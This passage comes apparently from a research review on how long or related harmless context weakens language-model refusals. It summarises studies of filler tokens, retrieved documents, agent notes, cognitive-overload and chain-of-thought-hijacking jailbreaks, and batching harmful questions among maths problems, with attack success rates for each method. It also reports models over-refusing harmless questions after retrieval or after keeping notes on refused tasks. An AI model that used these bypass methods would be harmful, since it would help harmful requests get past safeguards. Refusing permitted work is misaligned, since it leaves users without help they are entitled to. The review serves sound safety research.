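An agent has to act on a request as well as answer it, so filler can make it less cautious, less competent or both. Hadeliya and colleagues measured both effects in the agent experiment described earlier, published in December 2025 and based on the AgentHarm benchmark. Each run receives a harm score from 0 to 1 based on a checklist, which includes whether the agent used all the right tools in the right order. A separate judge decides whether the agent refused.

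In the main results, the filler was random tokens placed after the task. One run went as high as 800,000 tokens.

| Model | Advertised window | Refusal rate on harmful tasks as filler grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to either 40% or 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
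| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent. According to the abstract, refusals fell to about 10%, but according to the results section they halved, which would leave about 40%. The drop is therefore either 70 or 40 percentage points, which is large in either case.

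Grok 4 Fast did not carry out more harmful tasks despite the large drop in its refusal rate. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at no more than a twentieth of its advertised context window. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that refusals cannot explain the collapse, because the refusal rate was falling too. By 200,000 tokens, the agent could no longer do anything useful on either kind of task.

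At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was about a third of what it had been without filler, while its score on harmless tasks was half. The model also refused more often. A rough calculation suggests that lost ability and refusals together explain the fall in the harm score, with lost ability accounting for most of it. If lost ability halves the harm score, and the share of tasks that the agent doesn't refuse shrinks from 95% to 60%, the score should fall to 0.5 × 0.60/0.95, or 32% of its original value. This treats every refused run as scoring zero, which is not quite true, but the result is close to the measured score.

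At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate fell after its earlier rise, while its ability kept declining. At that length, it scored about the same on harmful tasks as on harmless ones. This counts against the idea that longer filler simply makes the model more cautious. A study that ended at 200,000 tokens would have reported only the rise in refusals.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 results are the easiest to interpret because the model remained competent. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and its harm score rose a little, as expected if filler weakens refusal. Near the limit of its context window, refusals rose sharply and the harm score returned to about its original level. (The team reports results for 200,000 tokens of filler, although it lists the model's window as 128,000.)

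GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that length erodes refusal. It refused most of the harmful tasks at every length tested, and its harm score, already low, fell slightly. The team stopped testing it on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens because the results were stable and the runs were expensive, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 could still do such tasks at 150,000 tokens.

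### Random words against readable text

Hadeliya and colleagues also compared random tokens with three other fillers, again placed after the task. The harm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed. GPT-4.1-nano's score was highest with fiction, followed by encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category, then random tokens, then descriptions of other tasks. For this model, random tokens are therefore a poor substitute for the documents that agents normally read, because they make it look less capable of harm than it would be with those documents.

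The list of other tasks, a harder kind of filler, contained harmful and harmless tasks and an instruction to ignore them and complete only the main one. An agent that did badly here may have confused the tasks, and some of its refusals may have been responses to a harmful task it was supposed to ignore. Grok 4 Fast showed no such ranking of filler types. Its scores with every type stayed close to its score without filler until they converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

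The results also varied by type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities began to rise sharply at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused none of the disinformation or copyright tasks at any length. But with 44 tasks across eight categories, each category has only five or six, so one unusual task can change a category's result considerably.

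### Refusals that come too late

A chatbot usually refuses before it has done anything, but an agent can search for a victim's details and open an account before declining to send the message. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal "delayed" if the agent used at least one tool first. They suspect that the early steps often look innocent by themselves, since a search has many more uses than a fraudulent post.

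Only a small percentage of the refusals were delayed. Their share grew with longer inputs, especially in Grok 4 Fast, and the team takes this as a sign that long inputs may impair an agent's ability to spot harm at the start. That's plausible, but the share could also grow just because immediate refusals fell. For example, if an agent makes 30 immediate and 3 delayed refusals without filler, and 10 immediate and 3 delayed refusals with it (invented figures), the delayed share rises from 9% to 23% although the number of delayed refusals stays the same. This may explain some of the growth in Grok 4 Fast, whose refusals fell overall. Either way, the refusal rate counts agents that stop partway through a task the same as those that refuse immediately, so it overstates how much protection refusal offers.

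Two design choices limit what the experiment can show about refusal. The team chose the easy, detailed versions of the tasks, which had the lowest refusal rates, so models may have started out less cautious than they would with a vaguer request. The detailed instructions also spare the agent any planning, and the team expects that agents would fail at shorter lengths on tasks that require it.

The other limit is that the results may reflect safety filters outside the models. The team reached three of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI. The companies handling a request may run their own filters, and a blocked request looks much like a refusal. If a filter catches a harmful task in a short input but misses it among 200,000 random tokens, the refusal rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed. Hadeliya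 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of filters from the models' own behavior. They also tested only models that were current in 2025, none of them from the Claude family.

### A newer model and a book about horses

The small fall that Fu and colleagues recorded in GPT-oss-120b is some evidence of how more recent models respond to long inputs. Lowet and Kurzeja provide more, using plainly irrelevant filler. They mainly studied a method of defending models, but they also tested an undefended one, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026.

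Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens of Basil Tozer's *The Horse in History* before each harmful request. The requests came from a pool of 259 and were already written as jailbreaks. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they put the jailbreak wording after the filler, next to the request, so adding more of the book did not separate the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was specific and convincing. They report the share of attacks that failed, which the table converts to an attack success rate.

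| Tokens of filler | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% |
| 8,192 | 47.5% |
| 16,384 | 49.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.1% |
| 65,536 | 64.1% |

The attack success rate fell slightly over the first 8,000 tokens of filler and didn't rise above its starting point until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 tokens. From there, it was 9 points higher than with no filler. That may be a real effect of length, but elsewhere the same study reports a 44% success rate without filler for what appears to be the same model and jailbreaks. The two baselines differ by 11 points, more than the 9-point increase, and Lowet and Kurzeja don't explain why. The early dip is also hard to interpret, because an answer too vague to be useful counts as a failed attack, just as a refusal does.

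Lowet and Kurzeja introduce this experiment by citing Kim and colleagues and Hadeliya and colleagues as having shown that long harmless text erodes safety by itself. That fairly summarizes the results for Llama-3.1-70B under a jailbreak instruction at many lengths, but it is a poor summary of the agent study, in which one model refused more, another lost the ability to do anything, and GPT-5 hardly changed.

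Their figures may understate how sensitive Qwen3.5-4B is to filler. They used only one of their four jailbreak methods for this test. They explain that with the other three, the length of the filler affected the undefended model so much that comparisons between defences became hard to interpret. They do not report whether longer filler made the model more or less likely to comply.

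## Surrounding text on the same subject as the request

Filler text such as a history of the horse is unrelated to the harmful request that follows it. But people who give a model a document usually want something done with it, so the request and the text share a subject. Harmless text on the same subject as the request could weaken refusal more than unrelated text does, because it may make the request look like ordinary document work, such as summarizing a report, or draw the model's attention away from the request. It may also supply material for a harmful answer, either directly or by calling up related knowledge from the model's training.

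Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing one feature of the text at a time. If refusal weakens simply because the request looks like document work, an article about gardening should weaken it about as much as an article on the request's subject, provided both are presented in the same way. If the text distracts the model, a single paragraph should have little effect and a long text a much larger one. If the text supplies material for the response, a document that contains the answer should have a far larger effect than one on the same subject that doesn't. If the harmful details in a response appear nowhere in the document, they must have come from the model's training.

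### The same length with a different subject

Lu and colleagues tested 400 randomly chosen LongSafety cases in four settings: the request alone, with random words from a large vocabulary, with a document from a case about a different safety issue, and with its original document. For each request, the three added texts had the same length. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama-3.1 models were all least safe with the original document, and about equally safe with random words and unrelated documents.

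The match between the document and the request explains that gap. Length cannot explain it, and neither can a generally risky subject, because the unrelated documents came from the same benchmark. A request about fraud, for example, might have appeared with an article on suicide, yet such documents had about the same effect as random words.

The three added texts differed less in their effect on the Llama models than on the GPT-4o models, so most of Llama's drop in safety probably came from something the texts shared, such as their length. This fits the earlier finding that Llama's safety kept falling as documents got longer.

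As in the main LongSafety comparison, part of the gap may come from rewriting and summarization requests, which make little sense without the document they refer to. Comparing only the other task types would give a cleaner estimate.

Lu and colleagues also looked at individual responses. When given a related document, GPT-4o mini listed methods of cyberattack and Llama-3.1-8B gave detailed tips for making fake news, although neither document contained such information. Both models had refused the same requests without the documents. Lu and colleagues suggest that related text can activate harmful knowledge that a model already has. They picked these cases for illustration, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often.

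### Harmless passages written for each request

Shah and colleagues tested related text with 80 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They used Llama-3.1-8B to write neutral, informative passages on the subject of each request. The passages were meant to leave out the answer, but the team doesn't report checking that they did. In the main experiment, the request came before the passages. A later section examines how this order affects the results.

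| Model | Attack success rate, request alone | Attack success rate, with related text | Approximate change, out of 80 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | −3 |

The last column is calculated here from the published rates. The rise in Llama-3.1-8B is much too large to be chance. The changes in Gemini and Mistral involve only a handful of behaviours each, so a second run could easily remove or reverse them. Mistral did, however, refuse less often as the text grew. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

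To see whether the subject mattered, Shah and colleagues replaced the passages with random web-page code (HTML) in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. The code raised the attack success rate much less. They hypothesize that the model attends to related text, which leaves less attention for the harmful request, and largely ignores unrelated text, but they report no measurements of attention. Web-page code also differs from prose in form as well as subject, so an essay on an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

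The paper's introduction calls context length itself "a primary driver of safety degradation", which is hard to reconcile with this result. If length were the main cause, long stretches of code should have degraded safety nearly as much as the passages did.

In two of the filler experiments described earlier, unrelated text appeared more effective. Kim, Lee and colleagues sharply raised the attack success rate against the same Llama model with unrelated essays and a jailbreak instruction. In the agent tests, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was higher with fiction than with related passages.

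The jailbreak instruction may account for some of the disagreement. With that instruction in place, the filler only had to weaken whatever resistance was left. Shah and colleagues used no such instruction, and related text may have done some of its work by making the request seem routine. Kim, Lee and colleagues' looser definition of success could also have made unrelated text look more dangerous than it would have under HarmBench's stricter scoring. (For guard models, related text has the opposite effect.)

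### When the system finds the documents itself

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Developers use it to keep answers accurate and up to date. Because the search looks for matching text, a harmful question tends to reach the model alongside passages on the same subject, even when the user isn't trying to disguise it.

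In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, all released in 2024 or earlier. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five passages from English Wikipedia, which it had to use as its only source. The guard model Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of another automatic judge 85% of the time.

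Two models and a manual review found a harmful answer to the question in only 5.3% of the sets of five passages. The table separates those sets from the harmless ones for six of the models.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, harmless documents | Unsafe answers, documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
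| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

With harmless documents, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 0.4 to 14.5 percentage points in nine of the eleven models and fell slightly in the other two. The median change was a rise of 7.5 points. That is a large relative increase for Llama-3-8B, which went from almost no unsafe answers to about one in thirteen, but it still answered more than 90% of the questions safely.

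The second column leaves out the questions that brought up harmful documents, while the first includes them. This makes little difference. Even if all of GPT-4o's unsafe answers without documents had been to questions in the second column, its unsafe rate without documents on those questions would have been 3.8%, still far below 11.4%.

Documents that contained a harmful answer were much more likely to lead to unsafe answers, as expected if the surrounding text gives the model material to use. But they were so rare that they accounted for only 18% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers in the RAG setting, so removing them all from the collection would have left most of the problem in place.

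Even a single passage, typically a paragraph or two, was enough to change the models' behaviour significantly, and more passages generally made them less safe. Distraction is unlikely to explain the initial change, because a question is hard to miss in so little text. Distraction could still contribute to the further decline, although extra passages add related material as well as length.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to a harmful use, and in others it had added information of its own, despite the instruction to use only the documents. When asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, Llama-3-8B refused without documents but wrote the guide when given five passages, including one about fighter planes in the Second World War. Only one of its recommendations came from the passages,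 and that was a tracking device police use to follow fleeing cars. The guide also suggested surrendering. The percentages of unsafe answers can therefore include answers that would be of little use to a criminal.

The researchers suspect that the task itself is partly responsible. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions, but in a RAG system their task is to combine information from sources, and the refusals may not carry over. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the documents' subject, because the researchers never gave the models harmful questions with unrelated documents. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference, so that part of the instruction was not the cause.

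Gemma-7B seems unaffected in the table, but some of its apparent caution came from failing to find information in the documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often wrongly claiming that the documents had no relevant information. No other model refused more than 5%.

Retrieved text can make some attacks less effective. An and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of characters that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions it normally refused. Most of the strings stopped working when documents accompanied the question, probably because the algorithm had tuned them to a particular input.

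### Agents that search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared the refusal rates of five small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, with those of agents that used the same models and could search Wikipedia or the web. On two sets of harmful requests, the Wikipedia agents refused between 7 and 29 percentage points less often than the models alone. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on one set fell from 96% to 68%, and GPT-4o mini's from 96% to 85%. Web search led to similar or larger drops in most cases.

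More accurate retrieval didn't change safety much, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text makes models less safe, largely regardless of what the text is. Their comparison of agents with bare models doesn't support so strong a claim, because agents also receive instructions about their tools and write their own search queries. Either difference could make a harmful request look more like a job to complete. Testing an agent with the same instructions but empty or unrelated search results would show how much the text itself contributes.

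They also say that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which other developers have altered to stop refusing. Some refusal rates on their social bias tests support this. Retrieval also weakened the agents' refusal of harmful requests, but on both sets of these requests, every agent still refused more often than the uncensored version of its model.

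### With the answer and without it

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) made a comparison that the earlier RAG studies lacked. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions in four settings: with no documents, with one Wikipedia article containing at least part of the answer, with related articles that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles on harmless subjects. GPT-4.1 mini checked that the related articles didn't contain the answer. The table gives the share of responses that included the specific harmful information from a reference answer.

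| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An encyclopedia article containing the answer raised the rate at which models gave the harmful information by at least 30 percentage points in all five models. This is the strongest evidence that surrounding text weakens safety by supplying material, and most developers would consider the encyclopedia a safe source. With related articles that lacked the answer, three models gave the harmful information less often than with no documents, and the other two only slightly more often.

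A response can be harmful without matching the reference answer, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three guard models vote on whether each response was unsafe. By that measure, adding related articles left the rates of unsafe responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral about the same or lower. Phi's low rate rose slightly, and Qwen's rose clearly. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related articles, its response stated that they lacked the information but then listed steps, which came from the model itself. With unrelated articles, its response stated only that they lacked the information.

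The researchers told the models to answer only from the documents, which could explain the very low rates with unrelated articles even if such text doesn't make models more careful. A model that follows this instruction can't answer a question about weapons from an article on gardens. In one example, Phi-4 refused a question without documents because it was harmful, but when given articles on botanical gardens, it refused because they didn't cover the subject. Both count as refusals, but the second would give no protection if the next search found the answer. The instruction probably lowered the rates with related articles too.

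Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long text alone isn't enough to make models unsafe, but they didn't match the lengths of the related and unrelated articles. In their published example, the related articles total about 34,000 characters and the unrelated ones about 8,000. The article with the answer has about 9,000, so extra length is a poor explanation for the biggest effect in the table.

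Their findings seem to conflict with those of An and colleagues, who found that harmless documents made most models less safe. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. An and colleagues included requests to write, for example, a guide or a misleading speech, and a model can write a speech from almost any related text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked questions with specific answers, which the documents may not contain. Lu and colleagues also found models safer at answering questions than at writing, summarizing or rewriting. The definitions of harm differ as well, since An and colleagues counted political campaigning and tailored financial advice as unsafe. Running both kinds of request with the same documents and judge would show whether the type of request explains the difference.

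### Notes from harmless tasks

The RAG studies above provide little evidence about the strongest models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because the study's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested one newer commercial model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in a related setting. Their agents saved notes on finished tasks, all of them harmless, and retrieved the most relevant notes for each new task. To check whether length had an effect, the researchers replaced the notes with an equal amount of extra detail in the agent's general instructions.

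| Model | Attack success rate, no notes | With notes | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

On harmful web browser tasks, the notes raised the attack success rate by 5 to 16 points, while the longer instructions raised it by at most 3. On a second benchmark, of dangerous household tasks, the notes again raised the rate in all five models, and the longer instructions changed it by no more than about 3 points in either direction. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes, not the added length.

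The notes described how to carry out similar steps, such as filling in a form, but did not discuss the harmful aim. Zhao and colleagues argue that the notes push agents towards acting because they record only how to complete tasks, never when to decline. This explanation is close to the idea that related text makes a harmful request look like ordinary work. But the researchers didn't try notes from unrelated tasks, so the experiment can't show whether any record of completed work would have the same effect.

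Some of the increase came from the agents' greater ability to complete tasks. The researchers examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without notes and unsafely with them. In 18% to 39% of these cases on the household benchmark, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a task it had previously failed. The share was highest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On the web benchmark, it was at most 17%.

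Retrieved text can also push models towards refusing. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep notes on harmful tasks they had refused, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but began to decline harmless ones. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines the same error in RAG by pairing harmless and harmful questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Whether models refused depended on the passages as well as the question, so they could refuse a harmless question because of what the search had found.

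## Harmless tasks that compete with the request

A model only has to read most filler and retrieved text. Even when Hadeliya and colleagues gave agents lists of other tasks, they told the agents to ignore those tasks. In other experiments, the model has to do extra work, such as solving a puzzle or answering a dozen maths questions, in the same response as the harmful request. Attack success rates rise steeply in most of these experiments, including one on models from 2026. The extra work may use up a limited capacity that refusing also requires. But these inputs also differ from the short, blunt requests in safety training, and the extra tasks make inputs and answers longer, which could also explain the rise.

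### An idea from psychology

Cognitive load theory is a theory of human learning based on the small capacity of working memory, which holds the information a person is using. A hard task takes up some of that capacity (intrinsic load), and irrelevant or badly presented material takes up additional capacity (extraneous load). Psychologists can measure load by giving people two tasks at once. The harder the first task is, the worse people do on the second.

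Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, applied cognitive load theory to language models. They expected a model to do worse on a measuring task as they added irrelevant tasks before it, and to fail completely once overloaded. If the measuring task was a harmful question, they expected the overloaded model to answer it. In their account, safety training and general knowledge compete for the same limited memory, and answering from general knowledge takes less effort than applying safety rules.

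The first test used 100 harmless questions from a chatbot benchmark. Three judge models compared each answer with the one the same model gave under no load. Scores for four models fell as load rose (p = 0.0048, so chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 200 tests). In a separate demonstration, six models wrote programs to draw an owl or a unicorn. The drawings got worse as load rose, and some models eventually stopped producing proper code.

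However, the researchers also disguised each question, so the model had to decode it before answering. Two Gemini models stopped producing drawing code once the question was disguised, before the researchers added any other task. Upadhayay and colleagues count decoding as a form of load, but confusion about the strange text would produce the same result.

They then used 232 harmful questions from one collection and 100 from the benchmark JailbreakBench. An automated procedure tried up to six levels of load on each question and stopped when a judge found a harmful answer. The table gives the share of questions that got a harmful answer at the lowest level and at any level.

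| Model | First collection, lowest load | First collection, any load | JailbreakBench, lowest load | JailbreakBench, any load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 100% | 58% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 91% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27% | 93% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 84% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22% | 75% | 0% | 49% |

The totals are cumulative, so they could not fall from one column to the next, but Upadhayay and colleagues present the rise as an effect of load. The procedure also tried several paraphrases of each question and counted a success if any of them worked. Six different attempts will usually produce more successes than one, even if load has no effect.

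On JailbreakBench, none of the 100 questions succeeded against GPT-4 at the two lowest levels, but 42 did at the third. Repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain that jump. However, each level added a new kind of task as well as more work, so the particular task added at the third level could be responsible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six levels. The researchers then designed new tasks and a new disguise by trial and error, and reached 53% on JailbreakBench. The need for different tasks suggests that overload wasn't the cause, because if it were, more of the same tasks should eventually have worked.

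### Long reasoning before a request

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can weaken refusal, although some researchers have proposed it as a way to strengthen refusal. The team gave models a long, harmless puzzle to solve before a harmful request. The attack success rate on 100 HarmBench requests was 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for o4-mini, 100% for Grok 3 Mini and 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet. It was 100% for four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

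One proposed explanation is that harmless tokens dilute an internal signal that leads the model to refuse. After thousands of tokens of puzzle reasoning, the harmful request receives only a small share of the model's attention.

The main results don't isolate the effect of long reasoning. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three other attacks, not with plain requests. Those attacks succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet at most 22% of the time. Their method also blended the request into the puzzle, and a second model kept revising the input based on whether the target had refused. The disguise and the repeated attempts could each have raised the success rate without long reasoning.

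Two smaller experiments varied the reasoning itself. In the first, the open model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The differences are large, but the extra reasoning was prompted by encouragement rather than a harmless puzzle, so the model may have used it to work out how to fulfil the request.

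The other experiment used the full puzzle method on GPT-5-mini, with 50 requests at each of three reasoning settings. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These rates differ by only a few requests, so they aren't evidence that more reasoning made the attack stronger. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting doesn't directly fix the length of the reasoning, but a 72% success rate at minimal effort suggests that much of the attack's success came from something other than long reasoning. Running the same blended requests with a very short puzzle would show how often the attack succeeds without it.

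### Side tasks and batches

The idea that unrelated material distracts models predates both of these studies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school maths problems and found that accuracy fell sharply. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, suspected that distraction would also make models worse at recognizing harm. They put the harmful request as a side task inside a complicated, unrelated main task, and told the model to refocus on the side task.

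Plain requests had succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the best input that an automated search found for each model, the success rate was 70% for Llama 2, about 65% for two versions of GPT-3.5 and 38% for GPT-4. On 470 requests that the search had not used, the same inputs succeeded 59% of the time for Llama 2, 60% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of the ones tested.

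Xiao and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately, using a weaker version that succeeded 34% of the time on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. When they stopped asking for the request to be hidden in a main task, the success rate fell to 2% on Llama 2 but didn't change on GPT-3.5. When they removed the instruction to return to the side task, the rate fell to 8% on GPT-3.5 and hardly changed on Llama 2. Distraction therefore seems to have mattered for only one of the models, although each figure comes from a single search and 50 requests.

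The most useful newer evidence comes from batch prompting, a common way to save money in which a user puts several questions into one input so that the model reads shared instructions only once. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one harmful question in a batch with eleven school maths problems, about 900 tokens in total. They are a different team from those behind HarDBench and the many-shot experiments. They also ran seven earlier attacks on the same models, including the related-text method of Shah and colleagues and, only at its lowest load, the attack from a 2025 follow-up to the overload study. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench for the batches and those two methods.

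| Model | Plain request | Batch of 12 | Related text | Overload, lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 55% | 40% | 9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 65% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | 82% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% | 8% | 10% |

The related-text and overload methods failed completely against GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though heavier loads might have done better. Both models answered more than half of the harmful questions when those questions came with school maths. The most successful of the seven earlier attacks had a success rate of 22% on GPT-5.3-Chat and 34% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

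The instructions that came with each batch also discouraged refusals and warnings. If the plain requests lacked those instructions, the instructions account for some of the rise. They can't account for most of the rise in Phi-4, because replacing the maths problems with harmless questions related to the harmful one cut the rate from 65% to 12%. The same change cut GPT-5.3-Chat's rate only from 52% to 42%, so the instructions could account for more of the rise in that model.

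That result is also the opposite of the finding for documents, where related text usually weakened refusal more than unrelated text did. Kim and colleagues suggest that related questions hide the harm less than unrelated ones do. A passage on the same subject can make a harmful request look like ordinary document work, but a series of separate questions on a suspicious subject may just give the model more reasons for caution.

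### Baselines, judges and length

The success rates in these studies are not comparable with one another, because the researchers started from different baselines and scored the answers differently.

| Study | Main comparison | Judge of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Upadhayay and colleagues | Successive levels of load | GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B, each of which sometimes judged its own answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three other attack methods | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also a target |
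| Xiao and colleagues | Plain requests | A classifier trained on pairs of requests and answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Plain requests | Majority vote of three guard models |

How answers are judged matters more than usual here, because a model given several tasks can blend them into an answer that complies but is useless. Xiao and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request. Kim and colleagues' three guard models agreed with GPT-5.3-Chat on 94% of the answers they checked.

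An answer can drift from the harmful request. In one example that Zhao and colleagues published, the request was for ways to stop a child labourer from talking to the police, but GPT-5's answer describes a supervisor who limits what an apprentice tells a safety inspector, to protect trade secrets. It never mentions a child, and much of it reads like an ordinary company policy. If the judge accepted many answers like this one, the near-perfect success rates overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

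None of these studies varied the number of tasks while holding the length fixed. Upadhayay and colleagues used the number of irrelevant tokens a model writes as a measure of load, so load and length rise together in their experiment. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has the same problem because it compared short prompts that had a single goal with long ones that contained several tasks and redundant text. With the long prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.5% to 4.0% for DeepSeek-R1-14B and from 29.2% to 0.6% for the 32B version. The paper attributes the drops to cognitive load, but the extra text could have caused them.

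In the opposite test, on Qwen-3-8B, Kim and colleagues kept the batch at twelve questions and added irrelevant text until the input grew from 936 to 4,000 tokens. The attack success rate went from 82% to 79%, so added length did not make the attack stronger. This is good evidence that the batch effect doesn't come from length alone, at least over a few thousand tokens. It doesn't show whether the attack succeeds more often with twelve tasks than with two in an input of the same size. Researchers could test this by filling 4,000 tokens with two long maths problems, a dozen medium ones or forty short ones, much as Kim, Lee and colleagues did with example dialogues in their many-shot study.

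### A shared limit or an unfamiliar input?

If refusal and other work draw on one limited resource, performance on both should fall together, and adding tasks should keep making both worse. The falling scores in the overload study fit the first prediction, but the batch results don't. Phi-4 solved 94.9% of school maths problems one at a time and 94.3% in batches of twelve, yet the success rate of attacks on it rose from zero to 65% in batches of that size. Llama-3.1-8B's maths score fell from 83.3% to 76.4%, much less than the 53-point rise in its harmful answers.

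The results don't support the second prediction either. The attack success rate rose steeply with the first few questions and then levelled off, with no further increase from 12 questions to 90. The attack also tended to work best when the harmful question was near the start of the batch, before the model had done much or any of the other work. In the overload and puzzle experiments, by contrast, the request came late.

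A defender of the shared-limit theory could reply that overload weakens safety first and leaves maths intact. Upadhayay and colleagues argue something similar, that general knowledge prevails when it competes for memory. But nearly any result would then fit the theory, because overload would explain performance on harmless tasks whether or not it fell.

Training results are also evidence against a fixed capacity limit. Kim and colleagues trained two models on 500 batches of five questions, each with one harmful question. Preference training cut the average attack success rate from 41.3% to 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 28.3% to 0.3% in Phi-4. Maths scores in batches changed by about 2 points. The models learned to refuse one question and answer the rest without any added capacity.

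Kim and colleagues think the underlying problem is a weak preference for refusing in batches, although that result seems to support unfamiliar input as the cause. When they trained the same models only on examples of the ideal response, the rates fell to 23.8% and 10.0%, so showing models some batches was not enough. They also tested four public reward models, which score answers for use in training, and found that the scoring advantage of refusal shrank as batches grew. In large batches, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything, perhaps because refusing everything also leaves every harmless question unanswered.

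The training comparison doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a cause. Both kinds of training introduced the models to batches, but only one also showed them which answer to avoid. A model may need that contrast to learn what to do in a new situation. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because switching from maths to related questions greatly changed the success rate in Phi-4, even though the input was still a batch of questions.

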